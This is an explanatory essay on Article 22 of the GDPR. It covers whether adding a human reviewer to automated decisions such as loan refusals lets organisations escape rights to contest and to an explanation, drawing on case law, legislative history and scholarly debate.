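# Human review of automated decisions and whether it weakens data-protection rights

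## Automated decisions, human review and Article 22 of the GDPR

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system reaches by processing data. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, public authorities to decide who qualifies for a benefit, and employers to sift job applications. The European Union's central rule on such decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have serious consequences for someone. Where it allows such decisions, it gives the person affected a right to have a human step in.

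### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. She enters her income, occupation and address, and the bank adds its own record of her past payments. All of this is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A program compares her with earlier borrowers and produces a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, described the assumption behind this method, which is that a person's behaviour can be predicted from the past behaviour of people with comparable characteristics.

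Calculating that score is profiling. Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Evaluation is the important part. A shop that sorts its customers by age to get an overview of its clientele is not profiling them, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), because it draws no conclusion about any individual. (The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed the guidelines.)

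The bank is the controller, which means it decides why and how to process the woman's data and is legally responsible for that processing. The duties in Article 22 fall on the bank, not on the program or the employee who operates it.

Once a loan application has been scored, the decision can be made in two ways, which the Article 29 Working Party also uses to explain the law. In the first, an employee looks at the score and decides whether to lend. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) calls this a partly automatic decision. In the second, the program decides and sends the answer to the applicant before any person has meaningfully assessed it, which makes it a solely automated decision.

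Both endings of the loan application involve profiling, so profiling alone does not bring a decision under Article 22. Profiling isn't required either, since a fine that follows automatically from a speed camera's reading is an automated decision made without it. Article 22 adds requirements only for the second ending, but the rest of the GDPR applies to both, so the bank needs a lawful basis for using the data, and the data must be accurate.

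### What paragraph 1 restricts

Article 22(1) gives people a right to be spared any decision that rests "solely on automated processing" (profiling included) and either has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The CJEU divides this into three conditions, all of which must be met.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court reads it broadly, relying on recital 71, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret them. The recital gives the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The court went beyond these examples and held that a score can itself be a decision when a lender relies on it heavily enough, which matters when one company produces the score and another uses it.

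The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, which the Article 29 Working Party takes to mean that no human takes part in the decision process. A decision is not solely automated if the program in effect only makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and weighs other factors before deciding. It is still solely automated if a person routinely passes along the program's results without influencing them. It is harder to say how much influence a person must have before the decision no longer counts as solely automated.

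Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect. Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or legal status, such as a cancelled contract, a refused housing benefit or a denial of citizenship. Other decisions can affect someone about as seriously without changing their legal rights, and the Working Party suggests that decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places could qualify. It admits that the threshold is difficult to state precisely. Most targeted advertising falls below it, for example a fashion advertisement shown to women of a certain age in Brussels. Repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial trouble might meet it. From here on, "significant decision" means a decision that meets this third condition, and the refusal of our applicant's loan is clearly one.

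The word "right" in paragraph 1 allowed two readings. If the paragraph gives people a right they must invoke, the bank may let the program refuse applicants until one of them objects, and an applicant who doesn't know that a program decided is unlikely to object. If it prohibits such decisions, the bank needs a legal ground before it switches the system on, whether or not anyone complains.

The Article 29 Working Party chose the second reading. It pointed out that recital 71 lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which makes little sense unless they are otherwise forbidden. Most legal scholars agreed, though Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, note at least one dissenter, Luca Tosoni. The CJEU settled the matter in December 2023, when it held that paragraph 1 is "a prohibition in principle" and can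 be breached even if nobody invokes it individually.

### The exceptions and the conditions attached to them

Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three cases.

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
2. EU law or the law of a member state authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

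A lender would probably look to the contract exception first, but it would have to show that automation is "necessary" and not merely convenient. The Article 29 Working Party considers that the exception fails if the controller could reach the same goal by another effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy. It accepts that volume can make automation necessary. Its example is an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, who may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without an automated first sift. On that reasoning, a large online lender could argue that automation is necessary, but a small bank with a few dozen applications a week would have a much weaker case.

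The second exception depends on legislation, and recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible use. The CJEU held that processing under a member state's law of this kind must still respect the GDPR's general principles and rest on one of its ordinary lawful bases.

Consent to a fully automated decision must be explicit, but the GDPR doesn't define "explicit". The Working Party explains that the standard is stricter because important decisions made by a machine alone carry risks that call for a high degree of individual control.

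Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must still give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Suppose the program refuses our applicant because her file shows an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. She can ask for a person to look at her case, and she can explain the mix-up and challenge the refusal. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision, which paragraph 3 does not mention.

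Paragraph 3 also does not cover the second exception, authorisation by law. In 2022 Lazcoz and de Hert described that route as vaguely drafted, since the GDPR requires "suitable" safeguards without naming any. A year later the CJEU filled most of that gap by reading the exception in the light of recital 71. It held that the authorising law must provide at least the same three rights and must oblige the controller to use sound statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. Every permitted route to a solely automated significant decision therefore includes a right to human intervention.

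Paragraph 4 is stricter about sensitive data, which the GDPR calls "special categories". These are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religion, philosophical convictions or membership of a trade union, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. A solely automated significant decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions also require suitable safeguards.

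This requirement applies in addition to paragraph 2. A bank that can show that automated lending is necessary for its contracts still needs an applicant's explicit consent, or a public-interest law that covers the case, to use her health records in the decision. Only recital 71 mentions children, stating that such decisions should not concern them.

The limits in paragraphs 1, 2 and 4, together with the rights in paragraph 3, are the Article 22 safeguards.

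### Before the decision or after it

A person can review an automated system's decision before or after it takes effect, and the legal consequences under the GDPR are nearly opposite. Lazcoz and de Hert illustrate the difference with two examples from a 2020 European Commission policy paper. In the first, a system proposes to reject a claim for social security benefits, but the rejection has no effect until an official has reviewed and validated it. This arrangement is called a human in the loop. In the second, known as human intervention on request, a system rejects a credit card application and the rejection takes effect at once, but the applicant can have a person review it later.

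In the loan example, if a bank employee properly assesses each application before the answer goes out, and can change that answer, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. The bank then needs none of the three exceptions and owes the applicant none of the rights in paragraph 3. This is why critics see the word "solely" as a way out of the safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that because paragraph 1 forbids significant decisions without a human, it in effect requires a human in the loop unless an exception applies.

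If the program refuses the loan and an employee reviews the refusal only after the applicant complains, the decision is still solely automated, and the bank needed an exception from the start. Review on request is one of the duties that come with the exception, so a bank cannot use it as a substitute for a valid exception.

The two kinds of review also have different purposes. Lazcoz and de Hert interpret the human in the loop as a way to ensure that the machine's output is never the only ground for the decision, while a human who reviews it on request serves the right to contest. They argue that this second review is a minimum, and that the main purpose of paragraph 3 is to let people challenge the outcome.

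A human in the loop therefore sees every case, at least on paper, while review on request reaches only those who ask for it. Lazcoz and de Hert cite two objections to review on request from the researcher Reuben Binns. The first is that challenging a decision takes time, knowledge and often money, which some people have more of than others. The second is that complaints reveal only mistakes that hurt the person affected, because an applicant who wrongly got a loan has no reason to object. Both objections seem right, and they count against relying on review on request alone. They do not show that reviewing every case works better, since that depends on what the reviewers do.

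### From French law to the GDPR

France adopted the first version of this rule in its data-protection law of January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that involves a judgement of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. It bars administrative bodies and private parties from using such a profile as the *sole* basis ("seul fondement") for a decision of that kind. Officials and companies could therefore comply by adding a human to the decision, but courts could not, because they were barred from using an automated profile as a basis at all. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

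Other jurisdictions adopted only the weaker ban. Portugal and Spain passed similar provisions in the early 1990s, and the European Union (1995) then put one into Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR later replaced. Article 15 required member states to grant people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

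The drafters already had lending in mind. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the European Commission's comment on the 1992 draft. A bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case, which would now be called having a human in the loop.

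Article 15 covered only decisions that evaluated someone's personal characteristics, whereas Article 22, as Lazcoz and de Hert read it, applies with or without profiling. Bygrave's example of a decision outside Article 15 is a bank automatically refusing to pay out cash because the account is empty. Article 15 had no special rule for sensitive data and did not mention human intervention as a safeguard. Its only example of a suitable measure was "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". But it was stricter about consent, which became an exception only under the GDPR. Article 15 also let each country choose between a prohibition and a right that people had to exercise. Bygrave records that Belgium chose the prohibition and Norway, which also implemented the Directive, chose the right.

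In practice, almost nobody used the right that preceded Article 22. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards because it rested on several ambiguous conditions and collapsed if any one of them failed. Two decades later, Lazcoz and de Hert describe a provision that authorities rarely enforced, few people understood and organisations could easily get around. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, written when the GDPR was new, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) judged Article 22 stronger on its face than its predecessor but doubted that it would have much practical effect on automated profiling.

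The record since then is somewhat better. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum surveyed decisions by European courts and data protection authorities and found that cases increased once the GDPR applied in 2018 (FPF, 2022). According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the EU's highest court did not rule on the right until its credit-scoring judgment of December 2023, 28 years after the Directive had introduced it.

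## What the human reviewer is supposed to achieve

Human review can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. A bank employee with no power to reverse refusals can still explain them patiently, which treats applicants with courtesy but does nothing about mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on why the bank or the law requires the review.

Laws that require human review rarely give a reason for it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision. The person may correct the system, take over when it breaks down, supply reasons, protect the dignity of those affected or carry the responsibility. Less obviously, the person may slow the process down, help people use the system, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or serve as evidence that someone has acted on the risks. One reviewer often fills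 several roles, and not all of them make decisions more accurate.

### Correct decisions, and decisions that fit the person

Most people would probably name error correction first. If a loan applicant's file shows a namesake's unpaid debt, someone needs to notice that the debt isn't hers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a reviewer who is meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. The reviewer also needs a way to discover that the result is wrong, which is harder because the file contains the same false debt that the program used.

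Michigan's unemployment agency tried policing benefit fraud without a human reviewer. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and charged them with fraud. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The comparison favours human review, although the reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, and they still let through many false accusations. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

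Reviewers may also have to correct bias, meaning results that fit the data but reproduce discrimination. One refused loan seldom reveals a pattern, so a reviewer who sees applications one at a time will struggle to detect bias without figures on how the system treats different groups.

A human reviewer can also correct a result that fits the data but is wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that assumes a patient can have a blood transfusion when it calculates the risk of a medical treatment. The calculation is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. To make this kind of correction, the reviewer needs facts that the system lacks and permission to depart from its answer.

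That permission conflicts with one of the main reasons for automating. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the conflict as an old one in public administration. Officials such as social workers and judges must follow rules so that everyone is treated alike, but must also use discretion to respond to individual circumstances, and more of one means less of the other. Agencies buy algorithms partly for consistency, then add a person for flexibility, usually without deciding how much of each they want. If two people with identical files apply for a loan and only one gets a lenient reviewer, the bank loses some of the consistency it wanted from automation.

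In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless. That seems right, and the objection applies to any reviewer told to rely on a system but not be influenced by it.

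### Respect, responsibility and someone to argue with

The people who drafted the European rule were concerned with more than accuracy. In 1990 the European Commission wrote that institutions holding extensive profiles of people could deprive them of the capacity to influence decisions based solely on their "data shadow". Lazcoz and de Hert, who quote this passage, connect it with human dignity. On this view, people should help determine how an institution sees them, even if its records are correct.

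Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane, so almost any reviewer will do. In the weak version, the human matters because of what they do, such as taking account of context or letting the affected person respond. The weak version is easier to defend, because an employee who spends a few seconds on an applicant's file and never hears from her does not seem to show her any respect.

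In 1992 the Commission raised a different worry, that a human decision-maker would attach too much weight to the seemingly objective results of sophisticated software and so abdicate responsibility. Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that human intervention is also meant to keep the controller in charge of its decisions and answerable for them. But the Commission was describing a process that already included a human, so adding a person does not remove this danger unless that person does some independent thinking.

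Human review can even move responsibility to the wrong place. Crootof and colleagues consider it fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, she may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and protecting the people who designed or bought the system. Green cites a case in Detroit where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

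Finally, a reviewer can be someone to argue with. A person who has lost a job or been refused parole needs reasons to decide whether to accept the outcome or fight it. A reviewer who doesn't know how the system reached its result can only invent a justification afterwards. Crootof and colleagues note that she needs this insight to give reasons honestly, but doesn't need the power to change the result.

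Contesting a decision requires more than contact with a human, because the reviewer must consider new information and be free to reach a different result. A clerk who can only reply that the computer won't allow anything else doesn't meet this requirement. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure), in addition to general regulation of AI systems.

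These purposes can conflict. Crootof and colleagues suggest there might be good reason to keep human judges in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, because human judges contribute to dignity and justification. Others might put accuracy first, and the choice should at least be made openly. Crootof and colleagues also warn that professions sometimes defend their jobs by claiming they are needed to catch errors. If the real aim is fewer errors, a better algorithm might achieve it more cheaply.

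### Should people have a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that the law should not guarantee a right to a human decision, at least for government decisions that allocate benefits or burdens. Since people design and train every algorithm, he says, the right has a distinct meaning only if it promises human judgement after the machine has classified someone. He then asks what that later judgement would add.

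Huq's first answer is that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can perform. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. He is also unpersuaded by the appeal to dignity, because standing before an official who ranks you in a hurry, and who may dislike you, can be more humiliating than receiving an impersonal result.

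Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but thinks it is misleading, because a reviewer who corrects a mistake like Taylor's may introduce new errors into other people's cases. He cares about the total number of errors. He points to American federal sentencing, where binding guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court freed judges from them in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some districts, and some studies also found wider racial disparities.

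The sentencing example shows that discretion makes decisions less consistent. It is weaker evidence about errors, because there is no correct sentence to check the judges' decisions against. The judges also used broad discretion in every case, whereas confirming that a criminal record belongs to the right Catherine Taylor requires much less discretion. Huq's comparison also depends on how good the machine is, and in Michigan the cases with human reviewers had the lower error rate.

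Reuben Binns, the critic of review on request, defends human judgement as a matter of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be judged on its own merits. Green draws on both Binns and Huq, accepting that a general right to a human decision may be unwise but agreeing with Binns that decisions involving ethical and contextual analysis need human judgement. The two positions are closer than they look, since Huq agrees that people could legitimately object to a machine deciding a question of moral reasoning. They differ mainly on how many official decisions are of that kind. Deciding whether a parent is neglecting a child certainly involves moral reasoning, whereas checking an income threshold involves hardly any.

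Huq would replace the right to a human with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese supports him and argues that governments should test and audit their systems thoroughly. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that human failings justify machine decisions, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes more human involvement before, after and above the individual decision, rather than a general right to a human in the loop.

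People have tended to prefer human decisions to automated ones. Green cites two studies from 2018 in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. That year the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city found far fewer of them once people chose where to look.

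Crootof and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But people cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for the decision in question or compiled by a third party. A bank that adds a human reviewer but keeps buying data from third parties may therefore leave people's larger concern unaddressed.

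All three studies predate the spread of AI chatbots, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026. Coglianese expects the preference for humans to weaken. He notes that eBay customers who have used the company's automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute, though a dispute over a purchase is very different from losing a benefit.

### Why legislators like the requirement

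Human review has become a standard legal response to automated decisions. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, read academic and news coverage, and looked for material from the vendors and managers of controversial American risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted the documents by the main principle each applied to human oversight.

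| Approach | Documents | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 proposed or enacted laws |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 enacted law, 3 guidance documents, 10 documents on the risk-assessment tools |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 proposed or enacted laws, 5 guidance documents |

The first group consists of Article 22 and provisions like it, including laws in Kenya and Brazil. Documents in the second group emphasize that a person remains free to disagree with the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, says its child-welfare tool does not dictate which reports of neglect its staff investigate. The third group goes further by trying to rule out token involvement, though Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven.

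The sample was not random, and Green chose the risk-assessment tools because they were controversial, so the totals don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. In the sample, lawmakers mostly used the word "solely", which leaves the most room for a token reviewer. Green's larger criticism is that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, when most of the experimental evidence suggests people do this badly.

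Part of the appeal is political, because a government that requires human review can allow a disputed system while appearing to restrain it. Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. The requirement is also easy to enact, because legislators don't have to decide how accurate a system must be or ban anything, and the organisations that use the system pay the reviewers.

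Vendors also benefit from human review. The company behind COMPAS advises staff to override its scores where appropriate, which makes it easier to blame them for a bad outcome. Human involvement can also help a developer avoid regulation. Crootof and colleagues explain that, under an American law on medical software, a program is likely to avoid the approval process for medical devices if it only provides recommendations to a health professional who can review the basis for them. Duke University's team worked with officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, counted as decision support.

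Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals promises both speed and human control. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a ruling, which a human referee then reviews. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, and most of that saving would have to come from the time the referee spends studying the case. Agreeing with the tool is also less trouble than disagreeing, because a referee who agrees signs the decision, while one who disagrees has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

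In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give that name to the use of human involvement as reassurance. Like "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues, humanwashing presents a system in the best light and leaves out its drawbacks. They blame the phrase "human in the loop". In early robotics, the loop consisted of sensors that sent information to a human supervisor, who sent instructions back to the machine. A system that scores loan applications normally has no such return path. The phrase also blurs the difference between controlling something and merely being kept informed, as when a colleague keeps you "in the loop".

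Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. If no effect is evident, they consider humanwashing likely. This test is sensible for a reviewer who is meant to catch errors, but too strict for one who is meant to explain decisions, since she can do that well without changing any. The paper is also an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is. Still, the label has legal consequences in Europe. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, and suspect that people will learn "not much" about the systems in which a human takes part.

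## What a person loses when a human takes part in the decision

A bank that has an employee decide on loan applications needs no exception under Article 22, and its applicants get no right to contest a refusal. Critics use this in a four-step argument against the rule itself.

1. The Article 22 safeguards apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.
2. If a human takes part in a decision, it no longer rests solely on automated processing, so the safeguards don't apply.
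3. A human can take part in name only. This costs an organisation little, and the person affected can rarely see it.
4. An organisation can therefore avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, so the rule rewards it for doing so.

In *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, Veale and Edwards (2017) examined a draft of the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, including its guidance on the word "solely". They found that the Working Party sometimes seemed to be making or extending rules rather than interpreting them. This matters for step 2 because the statement that a token human doesn't count comes from the guidelines and does not appear in Article 22.

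Green, citing Veale and Edwards and a 2019 article by Ben Wagner, writes that organisations can avoid rules on solely automated decisions by adding superficial human involvement. He adds that these rules do not cover many of the most disputed systems, such as those in criminal justice and child welfare, because a human usually makes the final decision. Where the rules do apply, he argues, any nominal human involvement meets the wording of the law, so they may encourage rubber-stamping, or approving a system's output without assessing the case.

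Sandra Wachter and colleagues raised the right to information. Like Edwards and Veale, they doubted that a right to an explanation would achieve much, because many algorithmic decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*.

A German case had already shown how this could happen under the older Directive. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice heard a dispute about how much the credit agency SCHUFA had to disclose about its scoring. The court found that the decision was not automated, because the program had only prepared the evidence and a human had decided. It therefore did not rule on how much people may learn about the logic of an automated decision.

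### Two refusals of the same loan

Suppose two banks use the same program and the same data, and both refuse the same woman. At the first bank, the program sends the refusal. At the second, a clerk looks at her score and signs the letter. Assume for now that the clerk does enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

| Provision of the GDPR | The program refuses her | The clerk refuses her |
|---|---|---|
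| Article 22(1) and (2): need for an exception | The bank must show contractual necessity, an authorising law or her explicit consent | The bank needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using her data |
| Article 22(3): challenging the refusal | She can have a person step in, give her point of view and contest the refusal | She has none of these rights |
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g): what the bank must tell her unprompted | That it makes automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences | The bank need not tell her any of this |
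| Article 15(1)(h): what the bank must tell her on request | The same, including an explanation of how the program reached her result | The bank need not explain the result |
| Article 22(4): sensitive data | The bank needs her explicit consent or a public-interest law, and suitable safeguards | The bank can use any of the ten grounds in Article 9(2) |

The first row matters most to organisations that could not justify full automation, such as a small bank with few applications, because they don't have to justify it if a clerk makes the decision.

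The information duties apply to the automated decisions covered by Article 22 and require meaningful information about the logic "at least in those cases". The words "at least" allow the second bank to tell its applicants more, but only weakly support a claim that it must. Its refusal letter might not mention a program, and the applicant may then not realise there is anything to ask about.

The difference shown in the row on sensitive data matters little in practice to a lender, because few of the other grounds in Article 9 suit a loan. It matters more to a hospital or a welfare office, because Article 9 has grounds for health care and for duties under social security law, but neither is enough to allow a solely automated significant decision.

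### How much explanation is at stake

For years it was unclear what the right to information about the "logic involved" entitled people to. In 2020 Zuiderveen Borgesius described a lively dispute about it. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé had argued, against the sceptics, that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The CJEU settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

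The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court calls CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

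In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, which did not allow her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had done enough, even though the company had sent her nothing further.

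CK then sued the city. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought that D&B should disclose the formula and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert also thought D&B should supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula and values.

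The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Vienna court might accept as sufficient an explanation of how far changes in her data would have led to a different result.

That kind of explanation would be very useful to our applicant. If the bank tells her that it would have lent her the money if her file hadn't shown an unpaid debt, she will know to check the debt and will soon find that it belongs to someone with the same name.

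A company also cannot refuse access just by citing a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

The court based the right to an explanation largely on the right to contest. Someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot challenge it effectively, so the explanation is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). The ruling is therefore limited to automated decisions as defined in Article 22(1). If an employee of the phone operator had properly assessed CK's application, the ruling would not have entitled her to this explanation.

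If a human had made the decision, CK could still have seen her credit profile and learned that D&B had rated her badly. The court treated the profile as personal data covered by the general right of access, which applies whoever makes the decision. But it treated the explanation of why this profile differed from the favourable one as part of the "logic involved", so she would not have been entitled to that explanation.

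The judgment helps people who face solely automated decisions, and for that reason it strengthens the critics' argument. While scholars were still debating whether a right to an explanation existed, a bank gained little by avoiding it. Now the bank has to give an intelligible explanation and may have to show its trade secrets to a regulator, so it saves more by having a clerk sign. (The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* lists alongside the GDPR's.)

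### The wider wording that Parliament wanted

The European Commission's original proposal for the GDPR kept the Directive's word "solely", but legislators had an alternative during the negotiations. In November 2013, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee submitted a report by Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member, to the full Parliament. Under the committee's version, profiling with legal or similarly significant effects was not to be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Personal data protection* (2013).

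The full Parliament adopted the committee's 207 amendments on 12 March 2014. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets them out beside the Commission's text and records that Albrecht told the chamber nearly all political groups supported the compromise.

Parliament's version would have changed most of the right-hand column in the table. It allowed profiling with significant effects only on the basis of contract, legal authorisation or consent, whether or not a human took part in the decision. It also required human assessment and an explanation of the decision. Controllers would have had to provide meaningful information about the logic of "any automated processing", so the second bank would have had to tell its applicant roughly as much as the first. If its clerk merely signed off on the result of the score,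 the decision would have been predominantly automated, which Parliament's text prohibited.

Parliament's proposed article did not define "predominantly". If a clerk follows the score in 95 of 100 cases, it is hard to say whether the score predominates in all 95 or only in those where the clerk had doubts and gave way. The article also dealt only with profiling, so unlike Article 22, it would not have covered an automatic speeding fine.

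The word "predominantly" was dropped during negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The final Article 22 uses "solely", and the information duties refer back to that article. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016) records that Parliament accepted the Council's text without amendment on 14 April 2016.

Parliament's amendment had demanded "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", and that phrase remains in recital 71. The CJEU relied on the recital in 2025 when it recognised CK's right to an explanation. Parliament therefore got a version of the right it had asked for, but only for solely automated decisions.

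This history makes it hard to describe the narrow scope of Article 22 as an oversight. A lawyer who argues today that the article covers any decision determined mostly by a score has to explain why the legislators left out the word "predominantly". But the omission doesn't show that they meant a meaningless signature to count as human involvement. They may have wanted to exempt decisions in which a human plays a real but smaller part, while still covering those in which the human plays no real part.

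The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, revised its data protection convention in 2018. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the revised text gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. He credits Veale and Edwards with the observation that this right is more generous than the GDPR's. The right applies even when the decision has no serious effects, and its wording does not require that a machine decided alone.

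### What the second applicant keeps

The woman whom the clerk refuses still has substantial protection, because the rest of the GDPR binds both banks. Among other duties, they must use her data fairly and openly and collect no more than they need. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU said that the right of access lets people check that their data are correct and that an organisation is using them lawfully. It also lets them use their other rights, for example to have data corrected or erased, to object to their use, or to claim compensation.

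These rights could solve our applicant's problem. She can ask the second bank for her data, see the debt, prove that it is someone else's and have it removed. The bank doesn't have to reconsider the refusal after correcting her file, whereas an applicant at the first bank could contest the refusal itself. This may not matter much for a loan, because she can apply again.

The right to correction helps less when the data are accurate but the conclusion is unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a model that predicts that 80% of the people in a certain postcode pay their bills late. A firm that refuses loans to everyone there also turns away the 20% who pay on time. If our applicant is one of them, her postcode is correct, so she has nothing to correct. Through the right of access, she can see her postcode and her score, but not necessarily that the postcode caused the score. The model is outside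 data protection law until someone applies it to her, because it doesn't refer to an identifiable person. She needs an explanation of the logic, but she has no clear right to one if a clerk made the decision.

The right to object in Article 21 is also limited. Apart from direct marketing and research, it covers only data that an organisation uses for a public task or for its own legitimate interests. It does not cover data that a bank needs to enter into a contract the applicant has asked for. Even where the right applies, the organisation can keep using the data if it demonstrates compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests.

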